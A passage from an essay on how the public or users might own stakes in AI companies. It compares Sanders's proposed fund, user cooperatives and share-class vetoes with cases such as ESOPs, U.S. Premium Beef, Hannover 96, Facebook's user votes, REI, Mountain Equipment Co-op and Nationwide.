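| Who votes the shares | A seven-member commission | No published terms |
| What a person receives | A payment that Sanders puts at over $1,000 a year to begin with | No published terms |
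| Position in December 2026 | Introduced on June 18, with no sign of a vote | No agreement announced |

Sanders's estimate assumes that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per person if all of it went to direct payments. The bill would also allow the money to be spent on health care, education and housing.

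It isn't clear that the fund would have enough money to make its payments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expects dividends to cover the payments. OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Paying its owners 5% of that each year would take $62.5 billion, and the company was losing money when Sanders introduced the bill. A ban on sales protects the fund from what happened to Russia's state companies, but it could also leave people owning half of a very valuable industry and receiving almost nothing from it for years.

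OpenAI's 5% would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation, up from $42.6 billion when the offer became public. Divided among everyone in the United States, that is about $180 each. If a fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $9. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up 5% of its stock, the yearly payment would be only about $100 per person.

But Sanders wants a 50% stake mainly for the votes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him in June that he supported public equity, but not that much. Sanders's team answered that the public needed half to have decision-making power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the government would also have half the seats on each company's board.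 With exactly half the votes, it could block a decision but would need some support from the other voters to pass one.

The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Separate seats would represent labor, privacy, public safety and expertise in AI safety. The fund would receive its stock "in exact proportion" to a company's existing equity, which seems to mean some of every class. I don't see how this would work at Anthropic, where most of the general vote belongs to a single share. If the fund got only half of the ordinary stock, the founders could still outvote it.

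Critics object to giving the government any role on company boards. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, thinks it would distort companies' incentives and slow innovation. Sanders would accept slower innovation, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which he cites as a model, may own no more than 10% of any public company. A limit like this stops a government from running the companies it invests in, whereas Sanders hopes to give the government that control.

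A better objection comes from B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, who said in the interview with Mother Jones that seeking power over AI companies through part-ownership partly concedes defeat on regulation. The US government doesn't need shares to restrict a model. In June, Anthropic switched off its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). Shares could make the government less willing to act, since it would lose money whenever it held back a profitable model. People at a RadicalxChange discussion had the same worry about the public, who might stop objecting to how companies use AI once they were earning money as part-owners.

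RadicalxChange suggests an arrangement that doesn't depend on dividends. A lab would name a price for each of its most capable models, pay the public a yearly fee based on that price, and have to sell the model to the government at that price if asked. If the fee were 5%, a lab that honestly valued its model at $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. If it claimed the model was worth $2 billion, it would pay only $100 million but could lose the model for a fifth of its value. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977. The government would need enough money to buy the model, though, and a lab might doubt that the government could find $10 billion at short notice.

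Neither main proposal seems close to becoming law. AFP reported in TAG24 that Sanders's bill had virtually no chance of passing, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. OpenAI could give away its own shares without waiting for Congress, but its offer was part of a plan for other developers to do the same, and it's unclear whether they would. The White House was also divided in June over where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in children's Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

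### Citizens and users

A public fund and a user cooperative would both hold shares for a large group of people, but with different rules for who belongs. Sanders's fund would pay people because they live in the United States, whether or not they use AI. A warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot would get the same payment as a programmer who uses Claude all day. In a cooperative that paid patronage dividends, the programmer would get far more, and the warehouse worker would get nothing unless she joined and used the service.

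Membership by citizenship is therefore fairer to people who never chose to use AI but are harmed by it. It also makes identity checks easier, because governments already keep records of their citizens. But it excludes most of the world. A Brazilian who has paid for ChatGPT for years, and whose writing may have helped train it, would have no claim on an American fund, but she could join a cooperative if its rules and Brazilian law allowed it.

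Dissatisfied members of a cooperative can elect a new board that deals only with the cooperative's business. Under Sanders's bill, people who disliked how the commission voted would have to elect a different president and Senate, then wait for them to appoint someone else. They also couldn't leave the fund with their part of the shares. Of the arrangements considered here, only direct ownership would allow that.

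## What members can decide through an indirect stake

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares, each with one vote. The founders own 30 million, two investors own 30 million each, and a cooperative of one million users owns the other 10 million, which gives it 10% of the votes. No member owns a share, but each member's part of the stake is equivalent to ten shares. At $50 a share, that part would be worth $500 on paper.

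### When a tenth of the votes changes nothing

Suppose the company wants to merge with a rival, and the merger needs a majority of all the shares. Any two of the three large holders have 60 million votes, so they can approve it however the cooperative votes. The cooperative and one large holder have only 40 million, which is too few to approve the merger or to stop it. As long as the founders and both investors vote, the cooperative's 10% never changes the result.

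A larger stake wouldn't necessarily help. If the cooperative owned 20% and the other three split the rest equally, each would have almost 27%, and any two could still outvote everyone else. The cooperative's position would improve only once it owned a quarter of the company.

The cooperative has a better chance of affecting the outcome in an election of directors. In Delaware, the candidates with the most votes normally win, even with less than half the vote. If each large holder backed a different person for the last seat, each candidate would have 30 million votes and the cooperative could choose between them. Founders and investors often prevent such contests by agreeing in advance who gets which seats.

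A charter can also provide for cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes on one candidate. In an election for ten seats, the cooperative could cast 100 million votes for one person. The other shareholders would have 900 million votes, but to win every seat they would have to split them among ten candidates, giving each 90 million, so the cooperative would get its director. With only nine seats, the same calculation would give a tie. One director in ten can't pass anything alone, but would see the board's papers and learn of a planned sale before the users did.

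Raising the threshold for a merger could help the cooperative more than doubling its stake would. If a merger needs two-thirds of all shares, two large holders fall short with their combined 60 million votes, but any three of the four holders have enough. The cooperative then has as much influence over the outcome as an investor with three times its shares. If the threshold rises to three-quarters, the cooperative's votes again make no difference. Together with two large holders, it has only 70 million votes, which is too few, and the three large holders can approve the merger without it.

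If the founders' shares carry ten votes each, however, the founders have 300 million of 370 million votes, or 81%, and can meet any of these thresholds alone. The cooperative's voting weight falls to 2.7%, although it still has a claim on a tenth of any dividends. Anthropic's founders can similarly settle ordinary majority votes, with a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

### A veto over listed acts

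Wiener suggests in *New Models for #platformcoop Design, Part 5* that shares could give a cooperative meaningful governance rights around the company's board. Ordinary shares carry almost no such rights in this example, so the cooperative would have to negotiate for them. The most useful right would probably be a protective provision, a charter term that bars the company from taking a listed action unless a named class of shareholders consents.

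Suppose the cooperative's 10 million shares form a separate class, Class U, and the charter forbids the company to merge or sell its main assets without that class's consent. A buyer offers $100 a share, and the founders and investors all accept. Including the founders' extra votes, they have 360 million of the 370 million votes, but the cooperative can still block the merger because the company must count Class U's votes separately.

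Like Wiener's golden share, this veto can't force the company to do anything, but the cooperative could bargain with it. For example, it might agree to the merger if the buyer promised to keep a cheap subscription for five years. The founders and investors would foresee this when the cooperative asked for the veto, and might offer it fewer shares in return.

If the provision covers only mergers and asset sales, a buyer could avoid it by purchasing the founders' and investors' shares directly. Because the company itself would sell nothing, 90% of it would change hands without a shareholder vote. To prevent that, the cooperative would need a separate agreement in which the large holders promised not to sell control without its consent. The charter should also stop the company from issuing new Class U shares to a friendly investor, who could then outvote the cooperative within its own class.

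### How 25,001 members could direct ten million shares

The cooperative must then decide how to use its votes or its veto. Suppose it asks its million members and 5% respond. A majority of those 50,000 people is 25,001, and they can direct all 10 million shares. That is about 400 shares each, although each member's part of the stake is only ten. Their decision also covers the shares of the other 974,999 members, whatever those members would have preferred.

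With a veto, those 25,001 people could block a sale that every other shareholder wanted. A quorum, the obvious remedy, could make the problem worse. If at least 100,000 members had to vote and only 50,000 did, the cooperative couldn't consent and the sale would fail. The charter could avoid this by treating silence as consent after a deadline, say 60 days.

A cooperative can let its board decide how to vote the stake, or it can ballot its members and bind the board to vote the whole stake as the majority wishes. Under pass-through voting, each member instead tells the cooperative how to vote that member's ten shares. The cooperative then needs a rule for the shares of members who give no instruction. It could leave those shares unvoted or use mirrored voting, which divides them in the same proportions as the shares with instructions.

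The choice can determine whether the merger passes. Suppose again that every share has one vote, and that approval requires two-thirds of all shares. Both investors support the merger and the founders oppose it. Of the 50,000 members who respond, 30,000 want the merger and 20,000 don't.

| Rule in the cooperative | Its shares in favor | All shares in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board votes as it judges | 10 million or none | 70 million or 60 million | The board decides |
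| Majority binds the whole stake | 10 million | 70 million | Passes |
| Pass-through, silent members' shares unvoted | 300,000 | 60.3 million | Fails |
| Pass-through, silent members' shares mirrored | 6 million | 66 million | Fails |

Most members who voted wanted the merger, but it fails under either kind of pass-through voting. Pass-through voting treats each member more fairly, because a member who opposes the merger doesn't have ten shares voted in favor of it, but it also splits an already small stake. A binding instruction gives the members more power as a group, at the expense of those who lost the ballot.

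A board that can use its own judgment when voting is better at negotiating. It can read confidential terms that the cooperative couldn't send to a million members, and it can change its mind if the buyer improves the offer the night before the meeting. Members might reasonably leave routine matters to the board but vote on a sale of the company themselves.

### What workers decide in employee stock plans

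US law makes a similar division for employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs). In an ESOP, a trust holds shares in the employer for the workers, and a trustee votes them as the legal shareholder. The workers are therefore quite like members of a cooperative that owns shares. The trust often borrows money to buy the shares, then allocates them to workers' accounts as it repays the loan.

Under section 409 of the U.S. Code (2018), workers in a private company can tell the trustee how to vote the shares in their accounts on a merger or consolidation, a recapitalization or reclassification of the shares, a liquidation or dissolution, or a sale of substantially all the assets of a business. The list doesn't include electing directors, so the trustee can do that without asking the workers. Workers in listed companies can direct the votes of the shares in their accounts on every matter.

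Most of the listed events never happen at a typical ESOP company, according to *What voting rights do ESOP participants have*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership. The exception is a sale of all or nearly all of the company's assets. Workers have no required vote if a buyer purchases the company's stock instead, a gap that a buyer could also use to get around Class U. A person could therefore own shares through an ESOP for an entire career without ever directing a vote.

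The trustee also votes any shares that the trust has not yet allocated, unless the company's bylaws require the trustee to mirror the workers' votes. In a young plan with a large loan, the unallocated shares could easily outnumber the allocated ones. Companies may give workers a say on more matters than the law requires. Section 409 also lets a plan give each worker one vote on the listed events, regardless of how many shares are in the worker's account. The trustee then votes the plan's shares in the same proportions as the workers' votes. This is close to what a cooperative with mirrored voting would do.

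Employees almost never reject a good offer, according to NCEO's *ESOP Pass-Through Voting and the New DOL Guidance on Proxy Voting*. Some companies might still adopt wider pass-through voting on principle, or to make a purchase harder for an unwelcome buyer.

Members of an AI cooperative might be harder to persuade to sell than workers in an ESOP company. When an ESOP company is sold, the proceeds generally go into the workers' own accounts, so a high sale price makes each of them richer. Under ordinary cooperative rules, the money would go to the cooperative, and a member might see none of it for years. A member who uses the company's AI and expected the buyer to raise prices would have little reason to vote for the sale.

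Unlike the cooperative in the example, which owns a tenth of the company, an ESOP often owns most or all of its company, so its vote can settle whether a merger happens. Pass-through voting could make the votes on the cooperative's shares reflect its members' wishes more closely, but it wouldn't increase the shares' voting power.

### What U.S. Premium Beef kept

U.S. Premium Beef (USPB), which belongs to cattle producers, has been both a majority and a minority owner of the company that buys its cattle. According to its annual report for 2018 (*Form 10-K*), USPB began as a cooperative in 1997, when it acquired a stake in what is now National Beef, one of the largest beef processors in the United States. It became National Beef's majority owner in 2003. The next year, its shareholders voted to turn the cooperative into a limited liability company, which divides profits according to the units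 people own instead of the cattle they deliver.

At the end of 2011, USPB sold 56% of National Beef to Leucadia, an investment company, for about $647 million and kept 15%. USPB's chief executive, Steve Hunt, said the sale would meet the producers' "liquidity desires" while preserving their system for supplying cattle, according to The National Provisioner's *National Beef sells majority ownership to Leucadia National Corporation*. The producers gave up control for cash but tried to keep the supply system, the part of the relationship that mattered most to their businesses.

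In 2018, the Brazilian company Marfrig bought 51% of National Beef, and Leucadia kept 31%. Ag Proud's *Marfrig becomes the world's second largest beef processor* reported that Marfrig would nominate five of the new board's nine members, Leucadia two, and the other minority owners two. Marfrig's nominees could therefore win any ordinary board vote without USPB's support.

National Beef Packing Company's *Fourth Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2019) treated two minority owners very differently. Jefferies, formerly Leucadia, owned about twice as much as USPB. The company needed Jefferies' approval for 15 items, including a sale of the business, new equity, extra borrowing and a change of tax accountants. A separate list of matters that needed approval from both Jefferies' managers and USPB's had only one entry. It covered withdrawal from a particular union pension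 fund and applied only if none of the three main credit rating agencies still rated Marfrig.

So USPB had a stake about half the size of Jefferies' but far fewer than half as many vetoes. Jefferies had sold control the year before, which presumably put it in a strong position to ask for them. A cooperative is best placed to ask for a veto before it hands over its shares or its members' business, while the other side still needs them.

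USPB did keep some useful rights that don't depend on winning a vote:

- **New units.** National Beef must normally offer its owners the chance to buy new units in proportion to their stakes, at the price it would offer anyone else. This doesn't apply to units it issues to staff or uses to buy another business.
- **Cash.** National Beef must pay out its excess cash within 60 days of the end of each financial year, if its lenders and the law allow it. Each owner gets a part in proportion to its stake, so the majority can't pay only itself.
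- **A separate count.** For anything that requires what the agreement calls "Member Consent", the count leaves out the units that Marfrig and Jefferies own. USPB owned about 85% of the remaining units, so it could decide the outcome almost alone.

USPB has used the first of these rights. In September 2025, it reported paying about $30.1 million for 130 new units, which kept its stake at 15.0729% (U.S. Premium Beef, 2025). The right prevents dilution only if the cooperative can afford the new units when they are offered, and an AI company might charge much more. The other two rights cost nothing to exercise. The separate count would suit an AI cooperative especially well, because it could give a small stake real influence over a few chosen matters while leaving ordinary control with the founders.

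The producers' most valuable right may be in a different contract. USPB's 2018 report describes an agreement that requires National Beef to buy 735,385 cattle a year from USPB's members, at prices at least as favorable as those under any other pricing grid National Beef uses. A user cooperative could ask an AI company for something similar, such as a promise that no comparable customer would pay less than its members.

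National Beef had reason to agree because USPB's members and associates supplied about a quarter of its cattle in 2018, and it would otherwise have had to replace them. A million subscribers would probably be a much smaller part of a leading AI developer's business. The cattle agreement became less secure after 2022, because it then renewed for only a year at a time and either side could end it by giving notice.

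The producers hold these rights only indirectly, through USPB. Under the 2019 agreement, generally only National Beef, its board and its direct owners can enforce the terms. If National Beef withheld the excess cash, USPB could sue for it, but a rancher who owned part of USPB could only press USPB to act.

### A football club that couldn't check its own vote

USPB's owners were free to sell their majority, but German football clubs must keep theirs to play in the top two divisions. Clifford Chance's *Tradition and Competition* (2025) explains that under the 50+1 rule, only members' associations may take part. An association can put its professional team into a company, but it must then hold 50% of the voting rights plus one vote, so members keep control even if investors own most of the capital.

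That should give fans much more power than a cooperative with a tenth of the shares. But at Hannover 96, a second-division club, nobody could establish whether the man who voted on the club's behalf had followed its instructions.

The parent club owned the management company that ran the professional team, and Martin Kind was that company's managing director. He was also the majority shareholder of the professional football business, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Investors*. He therefore had an investor's interests when he cast a vote that the rule was meant to keep under the members' control.

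On December 11, 2023, the 36 clubs in Germany's top two football divisions voted on whether to let their league, the DFL, negotiate with private equity investors. The investors would receive a share of television rights revenue over the next two decades. DW's *Green light for investors in German football* (2023) reports that 24 clubs voted in favor and ten against, with two abstentions. The plan needed a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes.

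Hannover's parent club had instructed Kind to vote no. Other clubs' statements about how they had voted led people to infer that he had voted yes, which would have made his vote decisive. Kind wouldn't tell even his own club, on the grounds that the ballot was secret. He also questioned whether the clubs that said they had voted no had really done so, according to Aussiedlerbote's *The dispute over the child vote is now getting dirty*. (The odd title comes from translating Kind's surname.)

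The league abandoned the plan in February 2024. The DFL (2024) maintained that the vote was legally valid but acknowledged that the situation at Hannover had kept it from being widely accepted. The conflict had also begun to put matches at risk. Hannover's members got the result their club had asked for, but only after a public dispute.

In August 2026, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, finished a long review of the 50+1 rule and criticized the league. The league had accepted Hannover's structure largely because the club had the right to give Kind instructions. It knew about the club's instruction before the vote but didn't consistently check whether he followed it. The authority still considers the rule lawful if the league applies it consistently. The league, now called the Bundesliga, has promised to keep the rule and work out a solution with the clubs.

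The Bundeskartellamt also found that the league hadn't done enough to ensure every club let fans join as voting members. An association can hold a majority of the votes and still represent very few people if it rarely admits new members. A company that gave shares to a user cooperative would need to check that the cooperative let users join as voting members, or a few hundred early members could speak for all the company's users.

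A related court case suggests that punishing someone for ignoring an instruction may not undo the vote. In *II ZR 71/23* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered the parent club's earlier vote to dismiss Kind. The club had voted at a shareholders' meeting, although the management company's articles gave the power to dismiss him to a supervisory board. The court held that such a decision could be challenged but wasn't automatically void. The law firm ADVANT Beiten, in *German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) confirms removal from office* (2024), explains that a vote that breaks a voting agreement still counts, even if every shareholder signed the agreement.

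In that case the principle helped the club, because its vote against Kind stood. It could just as easily hurt a cooperative. If the cooperative's president voted for a merger that its members had rejected, the cooperative might be able to dismiss or sue the president, but the companies could already have merged by then. German law wouldn't govern a Delaware company, but a cooperative with a stake in one would also be much safer preventing a wrong vote than trying to reverse it.

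Prevention should be fairly easy. The cooperative could publish every vote it casts and send the company a signed form with the members' instruction before the meeting. It could also bar anyone with a personal stake in the company from voting its shares. The strongest protection would be for the company's charter to define Class U's consent as a ballot of the cooperative's members. The company would then have to see the ballot result and couldn't accept a president's signature alone.

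### What each kind of owner can do

Courts tend to recognize direct shareholders, not people who hold an interest through them. The Bundesgerichtshof (2024) ruled that people with only an indirect interest in a company couldn't bring a shareholder's claim on its behalf. US courts sometimes let a parent company's shareholders sue on behalf of its subsidiary, but a cooperative with 10% of an AI company isn't the company's parent, so members would still need the cooperative to sue for them.

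The table compares four people under typical US rules. The first uses a model from a lab that is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the second owns ordinary voting shares in such a lab. The third is a member of the cooperative in the example, and the fourth is a member of a cooperative that owns its whole business. Contracts and bylaws can change many of these rights. For instance, READ-COOP's owners must all agree to a sale, but they receive no share of the profits.

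| | PBC lab's user | Direct shareholder | Member of the 10% cooperative | Member of a full cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elects directors** | No | Yes, usually with one vote per share | Elects the cooperative's board, which normally votes its 10% | Yes, usually with one vote per member |
| **Blocks a sale** | No | Only with enough other votes | Only through the cooperative, which usually needs a protective provision | Yes, if enough members vote against it |
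| **Inspects records** | No | Yes, for a proper purpose | The cooperative's records; it must request the company's | Yes, within limits set by law and the bylaws |
| **Sues** | Over the contract or consumer law | Yes, but enforcing the PBC duty takes a large enough holding | Can sue the cooperative over membership rights, and the company only as a customer | Yes, over membership rights and some wrongs to the cooperative |
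| **Receives money** | No | Any dividends, and the price if they sell | Only what the cooperative receives and chooses to distribute | Usually part of any distributed surplus, according to use |

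## Whether members use their votes and whom those votes serve

Most members of large cooperatives don't vote. At Nationwide, a British lender owned by its savers and borrowers, about 618,000 people took part in the annual ballot, roughly 4% of its 16 million members (*Results of AGM*, 2026). READ-COOP's 29% attendance was much higher, but it is tiny and many of its members are institutions. Turnout at a cooperative of chatbot users would probably be closer to Nationwide's. The few who voted would direct the cooperative's whole stake in a company, and they may want something quite different from the members who didn't vote.

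### Facebook's experiment with user votes

Facebook's users owned no part of the company, but between 2009 and 2012 they could vote on changes to its terms of service and privacy policy. Facebook held a vote if a proposed change drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, and the result bound the company only if over 30% of active users took part, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012).

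In Facebook's first vote, in April 2009, about 75% of voters preferred the company's new policies, but turnout was only 0.32%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. Around 640,000 people voted, and the rule required 60 million. Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result.

Facebook reported that 342,632 of its more than 900 million users took part in the second vote, in June 2012, and that 87% of voters wanted to keep the existing policies. This time the company applied the turnout threshold. Because turnout fell short, it treated the result as advice and adopted its changes anyway.

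That November, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. It told users that the system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Because the rules still applied, users got one last vote. The ballot had a single question, "Which documents should govern the Facebook site?", and users could choose the proposed documents or the existing ones (Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned that the proposed documents would also let Facebook combine its data with Instagram's. A user who wanted to keep the votes but didn't mind the data sharing had to accept or reject both changes together.

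Over seven days, 668,872 people voted, and 88% of them chose the existing documents. Schrage (2012) noted in *Our Site Governance Vote* that fewer than 1% of users had responded, although Facebook had publicized the vote by email and in their news feeds. Turnout was actually below 0.1%. The result would have bound the company only if more than 300 million people had voted, nearly as many as lived in the United States.

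Users were apathetic, which is easy to understand when each had one vote among a billion on two long legal documents. But the threshold made their apathy much more useful to Facebook. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, but the number of voters required had grown fivefold along with the user base, and the company honored only the result it liked. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports campaigners' complaints that the threshold and the one-week window were hard to meet.

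Users held these votes only because Facebook's policies provided for them, so Facebook could remove the votes by changing the policies. The Inference Cooperative's charter gives its members binding votes, but no large AI developer has promised its users anything similar. If a company's charter gave a user cooperative its own class of shares, the company couldn't take away the cooperative's rights by updating its terms of service.

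### What REI's members could reject

REI, an outdoor equipment retailer with 25 million members, is the largest consumer cooperative in the United States. Its 2025 board election shows that a determined minority can win when there is no turnout threshold.

Any REI member can apply to be a candidate, but a committee of the board chooses who appears on the ballot, as the chair explains in Carr (2025), *REI Co-op Board of Directors Announces 2025 Election Results*. In 2025, the committee nominated three people, two of them sitting directors, for three seats. It refused to include two candidates backed by the union that represents some REI workers, according to Co-op News' *REI members reject all three board candidates in election*. Members could vote for or against each nominee but could not choose anyone else.

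The union asked them to vote against all three, and none of the nominees received enough votes to be elected. REI Union credits a campaign that sent over 115,000 members to the voting site (*REI Members Reject Corporate-Backed Candidates in Historic Board Election*, 2025). That is less than half a percent of the membership, but REI's announcement gave no vote totals, so it is hard to tell how many people voted. Some members may have had other grievances, since REI had also drawn criticism for initially supporting a Trump appointee (Sanford, *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign*, 2025).

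The members had rejected the candidates but could not elect anyone else. Under REI's bylaws, the three seats stayed empty until the remaining directors filled them, though REI promised not to appoint the people members had just rejected.

The next election ended in January 2026. The winners were Rose Marcario, a former chief executive of the clothing company Patagonia; Chuck Sams, who once ran the National Park Service; and Ted Philip, a director since 2018 (REI, 2026). REI seems to have nominated Marcario and Sams to appeal to members who care about conservation. But it still gave priority to candidates who had led organizations of a similar size, so its nominees seem to have changed more than its way of choosing them. The board can defend this preference because REI lost $156 million in 2024, according to Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *REI Co-op Adds Board Members and Shares Union Talk Update*.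 However, favoring executives also makes it difficult for an ordinary member to stand.

In July 2026, James Sherwin-Smith became the first outside candidate in 24 years to stand for Nationwide's board. He said he had worked in financial services for over 20 years. The board told members that he lacked the skills for the job and gave them a "quick vote" option, which let them follow all of its recommendations in one action (LBC's *Nationwide boss sees pay packet nearly double after Virgin Money takeover*). He received 12.49% of the vote. Members may have agreed with the board about his experience, or many may have used the quick vote because it was easier. A user cooperative could learn more about what its members want by having them vote on each director separately.

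### Mountain Equipment Co-op's members lose their vote

Mountain Equipment Co-op (MEC), a Canadian retailer modelled on REI, sold its business without asking its members, who had a legal right to vote on the sale.

MEC had 5.8 million members, who had each paid C$5 to join. It borrowed heavily to open new stores after 2015 and was already losing money when the pandemic closed all its stores in March 2020. Its directors approached 66 lenders, failed to refinance the debt and began looking for a buyer. MEC had to repay the banks C$74 million by the end of September. That month, it entered insolvency proceedings and asked a court to approve a sale to Kingswood, an American investment firm.

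British Columbia's cooperative law and MEC's own rules both required a special resolution of the members for such a sale. But the federal law on insolvent companies lets a court authorize a sale without shareholders' approval, even when other laws require it. In *Mountain Equipment Co-Operative (Re)*, Judge Fitzpatrick (2020) treated MEC's members as the equivalent of shareholders and approved the sale.

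The directors had considered asking members for money but decided that an appeal was unlikely to raise enough and would damage the business by publicizing its troubles. They also argued that delay would be expensive, because MEC was losing money every week and the buyer needed to order stock for the holidays. Fitzpatrick accepted this. She reasoned that members had no real financial interest left, because even the best offer wouldn't repay the unsecured creditors in full. In February, MEC's balance sheet had still valued members' shares at C$192 million, or about C$33 each.

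A group of members had asked for a delay of at least two weeks to look for alternatives to the sale. They had raised over C$100,000 for legal costs, even though each had only C$5 at stake, but MEC's debts were far larger. Fitzpatrick thought the group had little chance of finding the money. She also noted that the sale would save most employees' jobs and that the buyer would honor the gift cards many members held.

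Lund (2023), in *Cooperative Difference in Insolvency Proceedings*, argues that the court paid too little attention to MEC's status as a cooperative and could have justified giving the members a remedy. The directors had spent months arranging the sale before members heard about it. MEC had postponed its June annual meeting because of the pandemic, so members had missed their usual chance to ask questions. Lund thinks the directors probably met their duty to the cooperative itself, which suggests that a cooperative's board can act lawfully without keeping its owners informed.

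The Conversation's *The MEC debacle is a predictable and avoidable governance failure* traces the problem to years before the sale, when MEC began to weaken its members' democratic voice. By the time the article appeared, more than 130,000 people had signed a petition against the sale. If a fraction of them had paid attention to the expansion plan in 2015, they might have achieved more than they could in court five years later.

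The same thing could happen to a veto over the sale of an AI company. A US bankruptcy court can also approve the sale of a company's assets without a shareholder vote. The veto of Class U, the cooperative's share class in the earlier example, would therefore be weakest when the company was failing and a rival might buy its models and users' data.

### Nationwide buys a bank

Nationwide was in no financial trouble when it agreed in March 2024 to buy Virgin Money, a bank, for £2.9 billion. Its members didn't get a vote because of two tests in the *Building Societies Act 1986*. A building society, the British name for a lender owned by its customers, must ask its members to approve a purchase only if both of these conditions apply:

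- In the opinion of the society's board, most of the target's income, resources or business has no connection with home loans.
- The price is at least 15% of the society's own funds.

The public argument was about the first condition. Critics said that Virgin Money's £1.5 billion of interest from home loans was less than half its income, so members should have voted. Nationwide also counted income from swaps, which are contracts that lenders use to manage changes in interest rates, and this raised the share above half (City AM's *Nationwide called out over ‘sneaky’ tactics in £2.9bn Virgin Money deal*). Whichever calculation was right, the Act left the decision to the board. Under the Act, a purchase also remains valid even if a society fails to hold a required vote.

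Nationwide's directors defended the purchase on its merits. The price was £1.5 billion below the stated value of Virgin Money's net assets, and Nationwide's *An update on our offer to buy Virgin Money* (2024) argued that the larger group could offer members better rates and business banking. Its chairman told members in a letter that the board had taken their comments into account (Nationwide, 2024). Co-op News reported that the society also polled 10,499 members and found 44% in favor, 48% neutral and 8% opposed. If that poll was accurate, the board would probably have won a vote.

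Nationwide's customers owned it but had no formal vote on its purchase of Virgin Money, and Nationwide may not have been free to offer them one. According to a column in The Guardian, it would have broken the UK's takeover code by insisting on a vote that the Act didn't require. The column added that a bank making such a purchase would have needed its shareholders' approval, because the deal enlarged Nationwide's balance sheet by a third. Virgin Money's shareholders did vote on the sale, and 89% approved it (Virgin Money, 2024).

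The purchase may well have been good for Nationwide's members, who have received about £1.5 billion in profit-sharing payments since 2023. But the case shows the risk of vague rules. If a cooperative's bylaws require a ballot on any "major" decision about its AI shares, the board will decide what counts as major. A rule requiring a ballot before the cooperative sells more than a tenth of those shares would leave much less room for argument.

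### Owners who want different things

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, gives a reason boards might prefer not to ask members. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he argues that shared ownership works best when the owners have similar interests, because such owners can make decisions more easily and trust managers to know what they want.

In Hansmann's theory, any group that deals with a business could own it, including its investors, workers, customers and suppliers. The groups that don't own it have to protect themselves through contracts, which can be costly if the business has a monopoly or knows more than they do. The group that owns it has to supervise the managers, bear the risk of losses and agree on what the business should do. He expects ownership to end up with whichever group's ownership makes the total of all these costs lowest.

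Investors agree easily, since most of them want the business to make money. Farmers who sell the same crop through a cooperative, or partners in a law firm who do similar work, also agree fairly easily. Hansmann finds fewer successful examples where workers have very different jobs, because they disagree more about pay and investment. Part of this pattern could have another explanation. Law firms need little capital, for example, so they could suit worker ownership even if the partners often disagreed.

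AI users differ much more in what they want than dairy farmers do. A student may want a lower price, while a clinic will gladly pay for strict privacy. Some novelists want a model that will write violent scenes, and some parents want one that won't. Security researchers complain when a model refuses to discuss how an attack works, but the businesses they protect may prefer that it refuse.

A majority vote can settle these disagreements badly. Suppose a cooperative with a million members votes on whether to let the company train on their conversations in return for a discount of $1 a month. For 600,000 members, this is a small gain. The other 400,000 discuss medical or legal matters with the model and would each pay $5 a month to keep those conversations private. The proposal passes, although the majority gains $600,000 a month and the minority loses privacy it values at $2 million a month.

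Sometimes a vote doesn't even show what the majority wants. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide what the cooperative should press the company for first:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Lower price | More privacy | Fewer refusals |
| Clinics | More privacy | Fewer refusals | Lower price |
| Programmers | Fewer refusals | Lower price | More privacy |

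Students and programmers would prefer a lower price to more privacy, students and clinics would prefer more privacy to fewer refusals, and clinics and programmers would prefer fewer refusals to a lower price. If the board holds a vote between two of these options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, the option it saves for last will win. A board could therefore get the result it wanted by choosing the order of the votes, even if every vote was counted correctly.

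Members can avoid some of these disputes. If each member can adjust the model, they don't all need the same tone or rules on fiction. A company can also ask each customer for permission to train on their conversations. A cooperative could admit only one kind of user, such as hospitals. Its members would agree more easily, but it could no longer claim to speak for users in general.

Limits on dangerous uses are harder to leave to individual choice. If each member could switch off the rule against helping with cyberattacks, it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted that help. Members would have to decide on the rule together, and the people with the most at stake might not be members.

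### When members gain and other people pay

Suppose a company blocks some requests about computer security. The block makes its model slightly less useful, which costs each of the cooperative's million members $20 a year. Removing it would help criminals and cause an extra $200 million of damage a year, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, or about 59 cents each. If the members vote to remove the block, each gains $20 a year and loses 59 cents, but the total damage exceeds their combined gain by $180 million.

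Real members wouldn't all vote this way. Facebook's voters opposed changes that would have cost most of them no money, and many REI members sided with the store's workers. People who bother to vote in a cooperative may care more about a cause than about saving $20. This is only partly reassuring, because a campaign against "censorship" by chatbots could also bring out 115,000 members.

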